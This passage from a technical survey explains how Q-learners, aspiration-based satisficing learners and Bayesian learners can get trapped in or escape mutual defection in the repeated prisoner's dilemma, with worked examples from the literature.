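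Grim trigger fares badly when both players keep experimenting. If each takes the wrong action in 1% of rounds, mutual cooperation lasts about 50 rounds on average. Mutual defection then lasts about 10,000 rounds, because it ends only when both players cooperate by accident in the same round. Geng and colleagues find that grim trigger becomes unstable when agents are very patient and rarely explore. The running game therefore has no robust cooperative equilibrium for learners of this kind.

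### When self-play Q-learners escape

In milder dilemmas win-stay, lose-shift is an equilibrium too, and Bertrand and colleagues prove that Q-learners can reach it from permanent defection. Their theorem rests on the following assumptions:

- Both players act from a single Q-table, each looking up the last round from its own point of view.
- Each player remembers one round.
- γ > (T − R)/(R − P), so that win-stay, lose-shift is an equilibrium.
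- The table initially recommends defection in every situation, and the players have just defected.
- The initial entries for cooperating are optimistic, within limits.

Write Q(DD, C) for the entry for cooperating after mutual defection, and likewise for the others. The limits are

P/(1 − γ) < Q(DD, C) < (P + γR)/(1 − γ²) < Q(CC, C) < R/(1 − γ),

and Q(DD, D) must also be below Q(CC, C). The outer bounds are the values of defecting together for ever and of cooperating together for ever. The middle one is the value of alternating between the two, starting with defection.

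In their main experiments, T = 3.8, R = 3.6, P = 2, S = 1.8 and γ = 0.6, so the three bounds are 5, 6.5 and 9. One table that satisfies them has 6 for cooperating and 7 for defecting after mutual defection, and 8 for cooperating and 8.5 for defecting after mutual cooperation. Suppose α = 0.1 and the players never experiment.

At first both players defect, and the only value in the table that changes is the 7 for defecting after mutual defection. It falls towards 5, the true value of mutual defection, and after 17 rounds it drops below the 6 for cooperating. Because both players use the same table, they switch to cooperating in the same round, and each gets 3.6 instead of the 1.8 a lone cooperator would have got.

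Defecting after mutual cooperation still has the higher Q-value, 8.5, so the players alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Bertrand and colleagues call this policy lose-shift. The 8.5 falls each time the players return to defection, and after four more rounds it is below 8. From round 22 on, both players cooperate in every round. They now follow win-stay, lose-shift, and Q(CC, C) climbs towards 9.

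The outcome depends on the initial values. If Q(DD, C) started at 4, the entry for defecting would settle at 5 and the players would defect forever. If Q(CC, C) started at 6, they would reach the alternating stage and stay there. Bertrand and colleagues ran the process from several starting tables that broke one of the conditions, and the players never reached win-stay, lose-shift in these runs.

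The guarantee is weaker with exploration. If α and ε are small enough, the players reach either the win-stay, lose-shift policy or the lose-shift policy with a probability as close to 1 as desired, in a number of rounds proportional to 1/α. Both count as cooperative in the theorem, although two lose-shift players defect in half of all rounds.

Bertrand and colleagues tested how much the players could explore and still end up cooperating. For each combination of α and ε, they ran 100 games of 2,000 rounds from optimistic initial values. Cooperation was more likely when α and ε were smaller, and no game ended in cooperation when the players took the lower-valued action 20% of the time. They also replaced the table with a neural network, which they trained first against a random player and then against itself, while exploration fell from 50% to 1%. The network reached win-stay, lose-shift after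 about 6,000 iterations.

Training against a random player is a practical way to produce optimistic Q-values. The random player cooperates half the time, so the agent learns to defect but overestimates what defecting will earn against a copy of itself. In the game above, every Q-value would be 7.25 for defecting and 7.05 for cooperating, while mutual defection is worth only 5. These values only roughly meet the theorem's conditions, since 7.05 exceeds the limit of 6.5 on Q(DD, C).

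The theorem does not cover the running game, where it would require γ to exceed 1. Without exploration, however, the same steps would work there. Two players who share one table and never explore always make the same move, so neither ever receives the temptation or sucker's payoff. Cooperation reached this way would not survive exploration. With enough of it, the players would learn that a single defection against win-stay, lose-shift yields slightly more than steady cooperation (20.1 versus 20 at γ = 0.9).

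The proof relies heavily on the players sharing a table. Because they share it, they all change their choice together, so no player ever has to cooperate alone.

### Two learners with separate tables

Agents that each keep their own table can coordinate only by chance. *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022) distinguishes this case, in which both agents learn at the same time, from the one Usui and Ueda analyse, in which they take turns learning.

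Ding, Zheng and colleagues (2023) simulated two Q-learning agents playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma in *Emergence of Cooperation in Two-agent Repeated Games with Reinforcement Learning*, with T = 1.2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −0.2. All Q-values started near zero, and the agents explored in 1% of rounds after a warm-up period with more exploration. Results were averaged over 50 runs of several million rounds each. The agents cooperated most when the learning rate α was low and the discount factor γ was high. After a stray defection, they typically both defected once and then went back to cooperating, which is the win-stay, lose-shift pattern. They always defected when α was high and γ was low, and cooperated some of the time when both were low.

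α controls how quickly new payoffs overwrite old estimates. Ding and colleagues describe a low α as a strong memory, though all their agents remember just one round. At α = 0.9, a single bad round replaces nine tenths of an old estimate, and there was almost no cooperation whether γ was 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9.

Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, study agents that never stop exploring and measure the share of time they spend in each pair of strategies. They prove that when α is small enough, the agents keep returning to every pair in which each strategy is a best response to some strategy. Any finite sequence of exploratory moves has a positive probability, so two agents that always defect will eventually, by chance, act as if they were following some other strategy for long enough to learn a new reply. Meylahn and Schäfer conjecture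 that in the long run the shares of time stop depending on where the agents started.

To predict which strategy gets the larger share, they compare how easily random experiments can reverse the order of two entries. The weakest point of a strategy is the situation in which its two entries are closest. For permanent defection, that gap is P − S. For win-stay, lose-shift, it is γ(R − P) − (T − R), the later loss from defecting minus the immediate gain. When exploration is rare, win-stay, lose-shift has the larger gap if

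γ > [(T − R) + (P − S)]/(R − P).

The numerator is the sum of what a player gains by defecting alone and what a player loses by cooperating alone. In the running game the right-hand side is 2, so the formula predicts that defection dominates however patient the players are.

The table rescales each game's payoffs so that R = 2 and P = 1, which makes the games easier to compare. Adding a constant to all payoffs, or multiplying them all by a positive number, does not change the dilemma. The last two columns show the γ that each condition requires.

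| Game | T | S | Win-stay, lose-shift is an equilibrium | Win-stay, lose-shift is more stable than defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running game | 3 | 0 | Above 1 (never) | Above 2 (never) |
| Usui and Ueda's simulations | 2.67 | 0.67 | Above 0.67 | Above 1 (never) |
| Ding and colleagues | 2.2 | 0.8 | Above 0.2 | Above 0.4 |
| Bertrand and colleagues | 2.125 | 0.875 | Above 0.125 | Above 0.25 |

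Both studies in which pairs of Q-learners learned to cooperate used mild dilemmas, where a lone defector gains little and a lone cooperator loses little. Their results are therefore no reason to expect cooperation in the running game.

More exploration raises the last threshold for γ. In Bertrand and colleagues' game, the threshold is about 0.76 when agents take the lower-valued action 20% of the time. Their experiments used a γ of 0.6, which is below this threshold. This fits their finding that no game at this exploration rate ended in cooperation, although the formula assumes separate tables.

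Meylahn and Schäfer tested the formula on 13,680 combinations of payoffs, α, ε and γ, with ten starting tables for each and 200 million rounds per run. They scored its predictions on a scale where 1 is perfect and always giving the same answer scores at most 0.5. The formula scored about 0.95 at predicting whether mutual defection would take up most of the rounds, but only 0.6 to 0.7 at predicting whether mutual cooperation would. Just past the boundary where the formula predicts that mutual defection stops dominating, agents often still don't cooperate. They spend much of their time in rounds where one exploits the other, with the roles split evenly between them. Grim trigger rarely appeared.

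### Conditions for leaving mutual defection

Whether Q-learners escape depends on five conditions.

- Memory: without it, the agents have no cooperative equilibrium. One round is enough for win-stay, lose-shift, and *Memory-two strategies forming symmetric mutual reinforcement learning equilibrium in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (2021) extends the search to two. It also helps to learn about whole strategies. When Geng and colleagues had a population choose among rules for responding to the partner's last move, and judge each rule by its long-run payoff, the agents passed through permanent defection and tit-for-tat and ended up cooperating nearly all the time.
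- Patience: γ has to exceed (T − R)/(R − P) before win-stay, lose-shift is an equilibrium. No amount of patience removes the equilibrium in which both defect, as Usui and Ueda show.
- Temptation: a smaller T helps, but it may not be enough. With the running game's other payoffs, Meylahn and Schäfer's formula requires T to be below 1 + γ, and so below R, at which point the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. The sucker's payoff has to rise as well.
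- Exploration: too much of it wrecks win-stay, lose-shift, as in Bertrand and colleagues' experiments, but too little can leave agents stuck. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026) studies a dilemma in which any defection moves both players to a degraded state where they earn nothing. With weak exploration, agents reached cooperation from only about half of the possible starting policies, and those that leaned strongly towards defection stayed there. More exploration helped them recover.
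- Starting values: Bertrand and colleagues' players escape only if they begin by overrating cooperation. Agents that explore for ever should in theory outgrow their starting values, but this can take very long. When α and ε were small, Meylahn and Schäfer found that runs from different starting tables still disagreed after 200 million rounds.

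## How aspiration levels create or remove the trap

The argument that no-regret learners must end in mutual defection doesn't apply to a learner that stops searching once its payoff is good enough. Herbert Simon called this satisficing. A satisficing learner compares each payoff with an aspiration level, repeats actions that reach it and moves away from actions that fall short. Win-stay, lose-shift is a simple case, with a fixed aspiration between 1 and 2 in the running game.

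### A fixed aspiration

In 2002 the sociologists Michael Macy and Andreas Flache published a model of such learners in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Gotts (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas*, replicated the model and worked out its dynamics. Each player cooperates with some probability and uses only its own past actions and payoffs. After every round it computes a stimulus s from its payoff and its aspiration A:

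s = (payoff − A) / (largest gap between A and any payoff in the game).

The player then adjusts p, the probability of the action it has just taken, using a learning rate l between 0 and 1:

p ← p + l · s · (1 − p) if s is positive,

p ← p + l · s · p if s is negative.

Suppose A = 1.5 and l = 0.5, and both players cooperate with probability 0.5. If both defect, each gets 1, the stimulus is −1/3, and each player's probability of cooperating rises to 0.58. If both cooperate, the stimulus is +1/3 and the probability also rises to 0.58. But if Row defects while Column cooperates, Row's success encourages defection and Column's disappointment discourages cooperation, so each player's probability of cooperating drops to 0.25.

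The table gives the stimulus a player receives from each outcome of the running game.

| Aspiration | Both cooperate (2) | Player exploits (3) | Player is exploited (0) | Both defect (1) | Where play can lock in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.6 | +1 | −0.2 | +0.2 | Mutual cooperation or mutual defection |
| 1.5 | +0.33 | +1 | −1 | −0.33 | Mutual cooperation |
| 2.5 | −0.2 | +0.2 | −1 | −0.6 | Nowhere |

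Izquierdo and colleagues simulated a dilemma with T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, in which both players had an aspiration of 0.5. Defecting always yields at least 1, which is above the aspiration, so every defection makes the next one more likely. Mutual cooperation also satisfies both players, and which outcome they reach depends on chance. Even when both players started out cooperating with probability 0.9, about 30% of runs ended in mutual defection.

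With an aspiration of 1.5, or any other value between P and R, mutual cooperation is the only outcome that satisfies both players, so play converges to it with probability 1, though this can take a very long time. With an aspiration of 2.5, a player is satisfied only when exploiting the other, so no outcome lasts, and slow learners end up cooperating with a probability of about 0.40 and earning about 1.40 per round.

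The aspiration that removes the trap also makes the learner exploitable. Against a partner who always defects, a learner with a fixed aspiration of 1.5 is never satisfied, so it keeps switching between cooperation and defection. It cooperates in about 37% of rounds and averages 0.63, less than the minimax payoff of 1. A learner with an aspiration of 0.5 would settle on defection and get 1.

### Crossing from one equilibrium to the other

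Macy and Flache described two kinds of state that attract these learners. In a self-reinforcing equilibrium, both players choose their actions with certainty and the outcome satisfies both, so neither ever changes action. In a self-correcting equilibrium, the players still get a mixture of good and bad payoffs, but the expected changes in their action probabilities cancel out. Izquierdo and colleagues also require play to return to a self-correcting equilibrium after a small deviation. Without this requirement, the definition would include a point in one stag hunt game from which small deviations grow.

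In the running game with A = 1.5, the self-reinforcing equilibrium is certain cooperation. To find the self-correcting one, let both players cooperate with probability p. When their actions match, p rises by l(1 − p)/3. When they differ, p falls by lp. The two effects balance when

(1 − p)/3 · [p² + (1 − p)²] = p · 2p(1 − p).

This reduces to 4p² + 2p − 1 = 0, so p is about 0.31. Each player then averages 1.31, which is below its aspiration, and about 48% of rounds are mutual defections. In the game with T = 4 and an aspiration of 2, which Macy and Flache studied at length, p is 0.37.

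The players can get from there to lasting cooperation only through a chance run of rounds in which their actions match, which Macy and Flache call stochastic collusion. Each such round, whether both cooperate or both defect, multiplies each player's probability of defecting by 1 − l/3. With l = 0.5, eleven matching rounds in a row lower it from 0.69 to below 0.1. Such a run has about a one in 200 chance of starting in any given round.

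Even when both players are almost certain to cooperate, their probability of cooperating moves on average back towards the self-correcting point. If both cooperate with probability 0.9, there is an 82% chance that their actions match and the probability rises to 0.917, and an 18% chance that they differ and it drops to 0.45. The expected change is therefore −0.07. But each rise makes the next one more likely, and the players have about a 29% chance of never defecting again. In the game with T = 4, Izquierdo and colleagues put that chance at about 44%.

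Slow learners need a much longer run of luck. With l = 1/16, an unbroken run from 0.69 to below 0.1 takes 92 rounds. Izquierdo and colleagues simulated the T = 4 game 1,000 times at each of two learning rates. With l = 0.5, nearly all players were almost certain to cooperate after 512 rounds. With l = 1/16, their probabilities of cooperating were still clustered around 0.37 after more than two million rounds, even though in theory they are certain to cooperate eventually.

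Occasional mistakes in choosing actions undermine the guarantee, because no run of mutual cooperation can then last forever. With l = 0.5 and mistakes in one round per thousand, players in the T = 4 game left cooperation from time to time but soon returned. With l = 0.25 they usually took much longer to return. Mistakes do more damage when the aspiration is 0.5. One accidental defection can start players on the way from mutual cooperation to mutual defection, but one accidental cooperation during mutual defection makes both players more committed to defecting, because it disappoints the player who cooperated and rewards the one who defected. The simulations suggest that mutual defection is the only stochastically stable state at this aspiration.

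Stochastic collusion does not depend on this updating formula. Flache and Macy (2002) combine the model with another standard model, Roth–Erev payoff matching, and find that both predict stochastic collusion.

### Aspirations that follow experience

People get used to what they receive. A simple way to model this is to move the aspiration part of the way towards each new payoff:

A ← λA + (1 − λ) · payoff.

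Suppose λ = 0.9 and Row's aspiration starts at 1.5. After 10 rounds of mutual defection it has fallen to 1.17, and after 30 rounds to 1.02. The payoff from mutual defection is now only 0.02 below Row's aspiration, compared with 0.5 at the start, so a learner that responds in proportion to the shortfall barely responds. If Row now tries cooperating and gets 0, its aspiration drops to 0.92. From then on, the payoff from mutual defection exceeds Row's aspiration and reinforces Row's defecting.

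Cooperation wears away in a similar way. After many rounds of mutual cooperation, Row's aspiration is close to 2, so another payoff of 2 barely reinforces cooperation. If Column defects once, Row's payoff now falls further below its aspiration than it would have at the start. If Row defects once and gets 3, its aspiration rises above 2, and mutual cooperation is no longer satisfactory.

In *Learning and Framing in Social Exchange*, Flache and Macy (2006) simulated this kind of habituation with fast learners and an initial aspiration of 2 in the T = 4 game. The players reached cooperation, lost it and went through periods of stable mutual defection, from which they could recover. Flache and Macy compare this with framing theory, in which repeated violations of a norm eventually destroy cooperation for good. Laboratory experiments in which cooperation steadily declines fit framing theory better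 than learning with fixed aspirations, where players keep recovering. Habituation brings the learning model closer to those experiments, although it still predicts recovery if players learn fast enough.

In the model of Karandikar, Mookherjee and colleagues (1998), players repeat any action that meets their aspiration, and otherwise switch with a probability that depends on the shortfall. Aspirations follow payoffs but occasionally shift at random. They found that if aspirations adjust slowly enough and the random shifts are rare enough, both players eventually cooperate most of the time.

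In the running game, slow adjustment helps because one tremble can end mutual defection but usually doesn't end mutual cooperation. Suppose both players are cooperating with aspirations near 2, and a tremble raises Row's to 2.1. Row may defect, Column will probably retaliate, and both then get 1. Their aspirations are still near 2, so both are disappointed and keep switching until they cooperate again. Now suppose both are defecting with aspirations near 1, and a tremble raises Row's to 1.1. Row may cooperate, which gives Column 3 and nudges Column's aspiration above 1 too. When they next defect together, neither is quite satisfied. If both happen to switch at once, they reach mutual cooperation, and their aspirations start to climb towards 2.

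These results do not apply directly to Macy and Flache's model. Izquierdo and colleagues point out that the proofs rely on inertia, a bias towards repeating the most recent action, and that the model does not include it.

### The satisficing algorithm

*Learning ε-Pareto Efficient Solutions With Minimal Knowledge Requirements Using Satisficing* (Crandall and Goodrich, 2004) studies a version of this rule, called the S-Algorithm, for any number of players and actions. Each agent starts with a high aspiration and updates it with the formula above. It repeats its action if its last payoff met its aspiration, and otherwise picks an action at random, however small the shortfall. It doesn't need to know the other agents' actions or anyone's payoffs in advance.

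Suppose two such agents play the running game with λ = 0.99 and initial aspirations of 3. At first neither can stay satisfied for long. Their payoffs average about 1.4 while they search, so their aspirations take around 95 rounds to fall to 2. Mutual cooperation then satisfies both, and they find it within about ten more rounds on average. They never leave it after that, because a payoff of 2 can't raise their aspirations above 2.

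Against a partner who always defects, the agent's aspiration keeps falling. It reaches 1 after about 160 rounds, and the agent soon settles on defection. A moving aspiration therefore eventually stops the exploitation that a fixed aspiration of 1.5 permits, but the agent is exploited for a long time first.

In the running game, two agents with the same λ can't get locked into mutual defection from this start, because that would require both aspirations to be at most 1. Every outcome gives the players at least 2 in total, so if their aspirations start with a sum above 2, the sum stays above 2.

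The protection disappears if the sucker's payoff is −2, because exploitation then gives the players a total of only 1. Aspirations can fall below 2 and reach 1 before the agents find mutual cooperation. The fall takes about 150 rounds when λ = 0.99, which is ample time to find mutual cooperation, but only about 14 when λ = 0.9, so the agents can easily miss it.

Crandall and Goodrich's general proof relies on the same race between searching and falling aspirations. They call an outcome ε-Pareto efficient if no joint action would give every agent more than ε extra. An aspiration can fall by at most δ = (1 − λ)(h − l) in one round, where h and l here stand for the highest and lowest payoffs. There are therefore at least ε/δ rounds in which only ε-Pareto efficient outcomes can satisfy everyone. In a share ρ of those rounds, the agents have a chance of hitting such an outcome, and with n agents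 and m actions each that chance is at least 1/mⁿ. The probability q of settling on an ε-Pareto efficient outcome then satisfies

q ≥ 1 − (1 − 1/mⁿ)^(ρε/δ).

With the running game's payoffs, ε = 0.5 and ρ = 1 (the value Crandall and Goodrich use in their plots), λ = 0.99 guarantees a probability of at least 99%. With λ = 0.9, the bound is only 38%. The bound also weakens quickly as agents are added. For ten agents with two actions and the same range of payoffs, λ = 0.99 guarantees less than 2%, and a 99% guarantee requires a λ of about 0.99996. Crandall and Goodrich say the bound is very pessimistic for many games. In their simulations of a three-action game of chicken, the agents did well at much lower values of λ.

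The guarantee fails if ρ is 0. This can happen when one agent has an action that gives it a fairly good payoff whatever the others do. Once its aspiration drops far enough, the agent repeats that action forever, even if another outcome would be better for everyone.

The theorem's efficiency standard also involves comparison only with single joint actions, so steady cooperation counts as efficient even in the variant with T = 5, where taking turns gives a higher average payoff. The S-Algorithm generally settles on one joint action and doesn't learn to alternate. As the *Survey of Self-Play in Reinforcement Learning* notes, the outcome need not be fair either.

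A proposal for infra-Bayesian agents, whose hypotheses only partly specify what can happen, is also based on starting with high demands and lowering them.

### Trembles that restart the search

The S-Algorithm needs a high initial aspiration, and it can't adapt if the payoffs change after it has settled. Crandall and Goodrich address both problems by adding trembles. When an agent is satisfied and its aspiration is close to its payoff, it starts a new search with probability η by raising its aspiration to slightly above the highest payoff it has seen. Initial aspirations then no longer matter, and suitable values of λ and η can bring the share of time the agents spend in ε-Pareto efficient outcomes as close to 1 as desired.

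Trembles can set off new searches, which take time. If a search takes 100 rounds and each of two agents trembles with probability 0.001 per round, they spend up to a sixth of the game searching. Cutting this probability to 0.0001 reduces the share to about a fiftieth, but the agents then take longer to notice that a better outcome has become available.

Crandall and Goodrich tested the algorithm with λ = 0.99 and η = 0.001. In a two-agent social dilemma with four actions, the agents settled on full cooperation 86.6% of the time, on two related Pareto-efficient outcomes 8.4% of the time and on inefficient outcomes 5% of the time. In battle of the sexes, where the two efficient outcomes have payoffs of (3, 4) and (4, 3), they settled on each outcome 50% of the time. An algorithm by Littman and Stone recommends the same split, but it needs the full payoff table.

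A satisficing rule can also lead to mutual defection if it defines satisfaction differently. *Satisficing Paths and Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games* (2021) studies agents that keep a policy when it is close to a best response to the others' policies. Such rules can drive play to equilibrium in symmetric games and two-player games, and mutual defection is the only equilibrium in the running game without memory.

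### Coordination games

Aspiration learning is easier when the players' interests coincide. In *Aspiration Learning in Coordination Games* (Chasparis, Arapostathis and Shamma, 2011), each agent's aspiration is an average of its past payoffs, weighted toward recent ones, with occasional random shifts. When an agent's payoff falls below its aspiration, the agent experiments with other actions, with a probability proportional to the shortfall. The paper corrects the model of Karandikar and colleagues and extends it to many players and actions.

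One of its examples is a stag hunt. Each player gets 4 if both choose A and 3 if both choose B. If they choose differently, the one who chose A gets 0 and the other gets 2. Both (A, A) and (B, B) are equilibria, and (A, A) is better for both players.

Suppose the players in the stag hunt are at (B, B) with aspirations near 3, and a tremble leads Row to try A. Row gets 0 and Column gets 2, so both are disappointed. They keep experimenting and may reach (A, A). In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a lone cooperator gives the defector its highest payoff, so the defector has no immediate reason to change. If the stag hunt players start at (A, A), a tremble may disrupt them, but they can't be satisfied with (B, B) while their aspirations remain above 3.

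Chasparis and colleagues define coordination games so that dissatisfaction can spread in this way. Every player must do at least as well in the desirable outcomes as in any other outcome. From any other outcome that is not an equilibrium, some player must be able to gain by changing their action without hurting anyone else. From any undesirable equilibrium, a sequence of moves by different players must be able to leave everyone worse off than at that equilibrium. The prisoner's dilemma fails the first condition if mutual cooperation is the desirable outcome, because a player who defects alone gets more than they would from mutual cooperation.

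In these games, making aspirations adjust slowly enough brings the share of time agents play efficient outcomes as close to 1 as desired. In symmetric coordination games, the agents also get the high payoffs equally often in the long run. This matters when several users share a wireless channel that only one can use at a time. The rule with content and discontent states works in almost all games, including those outside this class.

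Noisy payoffs can disrupt cooperation under these rules. After long cooperation in the running game, an S-Algorithm agent's aspiration is almost 2, so a noisy payoff of 1.9 sends it back to random search. According to *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements. Part A* (2025), the only earlier aspiration rule that handled noise required all agents to hold their actions fixed during synchronised exploration periods. The companion paper, *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Weakly-Acyclic Games with Noisy Utility Measurements* (2025), replaces the sharp threshold with gradual reinforcement, scaled by a factor that depends on the aspiration. The aspiration tracks average payoffs and changes more slowly than the strategy.

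### Aspirations based on what others earn

An agent may also judge its payoff by what others earn. Dixon (2000) models an economy with many markets, each containing a few competing firms that aspire to the average profit across the economy. Under fairly general assumptions, this pushes the firms in every market towards collusion. The same logic applies if many fixed pairs play the running game. No pair can average more than 2 per player, so a cooperating pair never falls below the population average. A defecting pair falls below it as soon as any other pair does better.

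Fixed pairs matter here. Vega-Redondo and Palomino study a large population whose members meet new partners every round and share an aspiration based on a population statistic such as the average payoff. If dissatisfied players switch readily enough, cooperation survives in the long run, but only partially.

Cooperation depends on players' aspiration levels in populations as well as in pairs. *Cooperation transitions in social games induced by aspiration-driven players* (2023) finds that judging one's own payoff against an aspiration level can favour cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, whereas imitating successful players favours defection. The effect varies nonlinearly with the aspiration level. When players respond sharply to the gap between payoff and aspiration, the population can get permanently trapped in one state. Occasional irrational choices make escape possible, but escape can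 take so long that the trap still matters in experiments.

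## Early beliefs that are never tested

A satisficing learner leaves mutual defection because its payoff falls short of its aspiration level, and it needs no theory of what its partner would do. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each of its hypotheses about the other player. It revises these probabilities after every round and plays the strategy with the highest expected discounted payoff. Unlike a no-regret learner, it can reason that cooperating now may change what its partner does later. It can still defect for ever, because what it sees depends on what it does. This can produce belief lock-in, where a belief persists, whether or not it is true, because acting on it never produces evidence against it.

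### A test that looks too expensive

Suppose an agent in the running game considers two hypotheses about its partner. The first is that the partner is responsive, meaning it defects until the agent cooperates and then cooperates for as long as the agent does. The second is that the partner is stubborn and always defects. The agent gives probability p to the first hypothesis and 1 − p to the second. While the agent defects, both hypotheses predict that the partner will defect too, so p stays the same however many rounds they play.

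Only a cooperative move can separate the hypotheses. It costs 1, because the agent gets 0 instead of 1. Assume for simplicity that the agent finds out how its partner has reacted before it has to move again. If the partner is stubborn, the agent goes back to defecting and loses nothing more. If the partner is responsive, both cooperate from then on, and the agent gains 1 in every later round, which is worth γ/(1 − γ) in total. The test is therefore worthwhile when

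p · γ/(1 − γ) > 1, or p > (1 − γ)/γ.

The threshold probability is 0.11 at γ = 0.9 and 0.01 at γ = 0.99. At γ = 0.5 or below, no probability is high enough. If the agent has to choose its next move before it sees the reaction, it must cooperate twice to complete the test, and the thresholds at γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99 rise to about 0.19 and 0.02.

When two such agents meet, each with γ = 0.9 and p = 0.05, both defect in every round and neither ever revises its beliefs. Yet both may be responsive. Each gave zero probability to its partner cooperating first, and Bayes' rule doesn't determine what to believe after an event of probability zero, so either agent might well respond to cooperation by cooperating. In that case, a single test by one of them would have raised both payoffs from 1 to 2 permanently.

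Patience helps these agents because, for any p above zero, a sufficiently patient agent runs the test. It did not help Q-learners stuck in mutual defection. Low initial Q-values for cooperating also discourage a Q-learner from cooperating, but one that explores at random keeps collecting some evidence.

The same mechanism can protect cooperation. Suppose two players are cooperating, and each believes the other plays grim trigger with probability q and cooperates unconditionally with probability 1 − q. A player who started defecting would gain 1 immediately, then in each later round lose 1 against grim trigger or gain 1 against an unconditional cooperator. Each player keeps cooperating if q is at least 1/(2γ), or 0.56 at γ = 0.9. This is true even if both are in fact unconditional cooperators and neither would punish a defection.

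### What a grain of truth guarantees

*Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) proves the best-known positive result about Bayesian learners in repeated games. Each player knows its own payoffs, holds a prior over the others' strategies and plays a best response to its beliefs. If each prior contains a grain of truth, meaning it gives positive probability to the others' actual strategies, the players learn to predict future play and eventually play approximately a Nash equilibrium.

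The grain of truth, meaning the prior probability w that a Bayesian learner assigns to the truth, can be very small. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) cites a standard bound on the learner's total prediction loss over an infinite sequence, which is proportional to the logarithm of 1/w. Reducing w from 1% to 0.01% therefore only doubles the bound. Since the total loss is finite, the errors must eventually approach zero.

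Levy (2015), in *Limits to Rational Learning*, explains what "approximately" means here. In an ε-equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by changing only their own strategy. For any ε above zero, play almost surely comes within ε of some ε-equilibrium and stays that close to one from then on, though which one may change. Levy constructs a six-player game in which play comes to resemble an exact equilibrium over any fixed number of rounds ahead, but never over the infinite future.

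This gap doesn't matter in the prisoner's dilemma, because mutual defection is an exact equilibrium. The two agents with p = 0.05 meet Kalai and Lehrer's condition from the start. Each is certain that it will see only defection as long as it defects, and each is right. They have nothing to learn about the path they are on, and the theorem doesn't cover other paths. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, draw the same distinction for an idealised Bayesian agent, which learns the value of the actions it takes but generally not of the others.

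The theorem limits how bad a trap can be. When players know the payoffs and see each other's moves, false beliefs about untried actions can only sustain play that some Nash equilibrium would also produce, so neither player can get stuck below its minimax payoff. In the running example, such beliefs can hold a player at a payoff of 1 per round, but not at 0.

### Can a prior contain the truth?

Each agent's strategy is a best response to its own prior, so an agent whose prior includes the other's actual strategy must have anticipated the result of the other's reasoning. Meulemans and colleagues describe how this can become circular. If agent 1's strategy is missing from agent 2's hypotheses, one can add it, but that changes agent 2's beliefs and possibly its best response. The new best response may be missing from agent 1's hypotheses, and adding it there can change agent 1's best response.

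In a working paper, Nachbar (1996) described a potential conflict between prediction and optimisation. Nachbar (2005), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, proved that in a large class of repeated games no beliefs can meet three conditions at once: players learn to forecast play whenever each uses a strategy the other anticipates, the sets of anticipated strategies are rich enough, and each player has a best response among the strategies the other anticipates.

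Matching pennies illustrates the conflict. Two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. Suppose each thinks the other is tossing a coin with an unknown but fixed bias. Each player's best response is to choose, without randomizing, the side more likely to win under its current estimate. Since neither player is tossing a coin, both are wrong about how the other chooses.

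Norman (2022) explains in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* that Nachbar's result does not cover games in which one action is at least as good as the others whatever the opponent does. The running game is one of these, since defection is dominant. Suppose each player thinks the other cooperates with a fixed but unknown probability, and considers all values equally likely. The best response is always to defect, which is one of the strategies the other player anticipates. After n defections, each player expects cooperation with probability 1/(n + 2), which is 8% after 10 rounds and 1% after 100. Both players learn to predict each other and respond optimally to their beliefs, and the result is mutual defection. Because this prior excludes partners who respond to what the player does, testing cooperation would not seem worthwhile to even the most patient player.

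Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, prove a negative result that doesn't depend on the players' priors, their learning rules or how far ahead they look. They change matching pennies so that neither player knows exactly how much the other values each outcome. If A is sure to show heads and B can predict this, B will show tails. But if A can predict that, A will want to show tails too. Both can therefore predict well only if at least one of them randomises, and a rational player randomises only if its two actions have exactly equal expected payoffs.

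That almost never happens, because B's values for the four outcomes would have to balance exactly at B's forecast after any given history, such as a 12.7% chance that A will show heads. If those values are drawn at random from a continuous range, the probability of an exact balance is zero. So in almost every round at least one player predicts badly, and play never comes close to a Nash equilibrium. An outside observer might not notice, since under some learning rules the overall frequencies of heads and tails still approach those of the equilibrium.

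The argument requires players who optimise exactly and a game without a predictable outcome. In the running example, defection remains dominant under small uncertainties about payoffs, so the players can easily predict each other. How well players predict each other also doesn't determine whether they reach a Pareto-optimal outcome. In matching pennies for money, every outcome is Pareto-optimal, however badly the players predict, because one player's gain is the other's loss.

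Norman gives a partial answer to Nachbar. The impossibility proof pairs each strategy with an "evil twin", an opponent against whom that strategy does badly. Consider a coordination game in which both players get 2 if Row plays H and Column plays T, 1 if Row plays T and Column plays H, and nothing if their choices match. If Row always plays H, its evil twin also always plays H, and Row would want to switch to T once it learned this. But the twin gets nothing either, so a player who faces a rational opponent never needs to predict such self-defeating play.

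Norman therefore requires only that players can learn the paths of play that result when both optimise. If Nachbar's third condition also holds, the players will approach a Nash equilibrium. Both conditions can be met in many coordination games. In one example, the players know that neither remembers more than a certain number of rounds, and they start with a uniform prior over all strategies within that limit. Games where players have to randomise, such as matching pennies, remain a problem. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that players will find the better of two equilibria. In the coordination game above, they could settle on 1 each instead of 2 each.

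### The dogmatic prior

In the running game, a failed test costs 1 or 2 in total, because the agent can always return to defecting. An agent that doesn't know its payoffs may fear something worse. Add a third hypothesis, with probability h, under which the first cooperative move brings a payoff of 0 in every round for ever. The test now pays only if

(p − h) · γ/(1 − γ) > 1.

If h is at least as large as p, this fails at every γ, because more patience increases the loss from a permanent disaster just as much as it increases the value of future cooperation.

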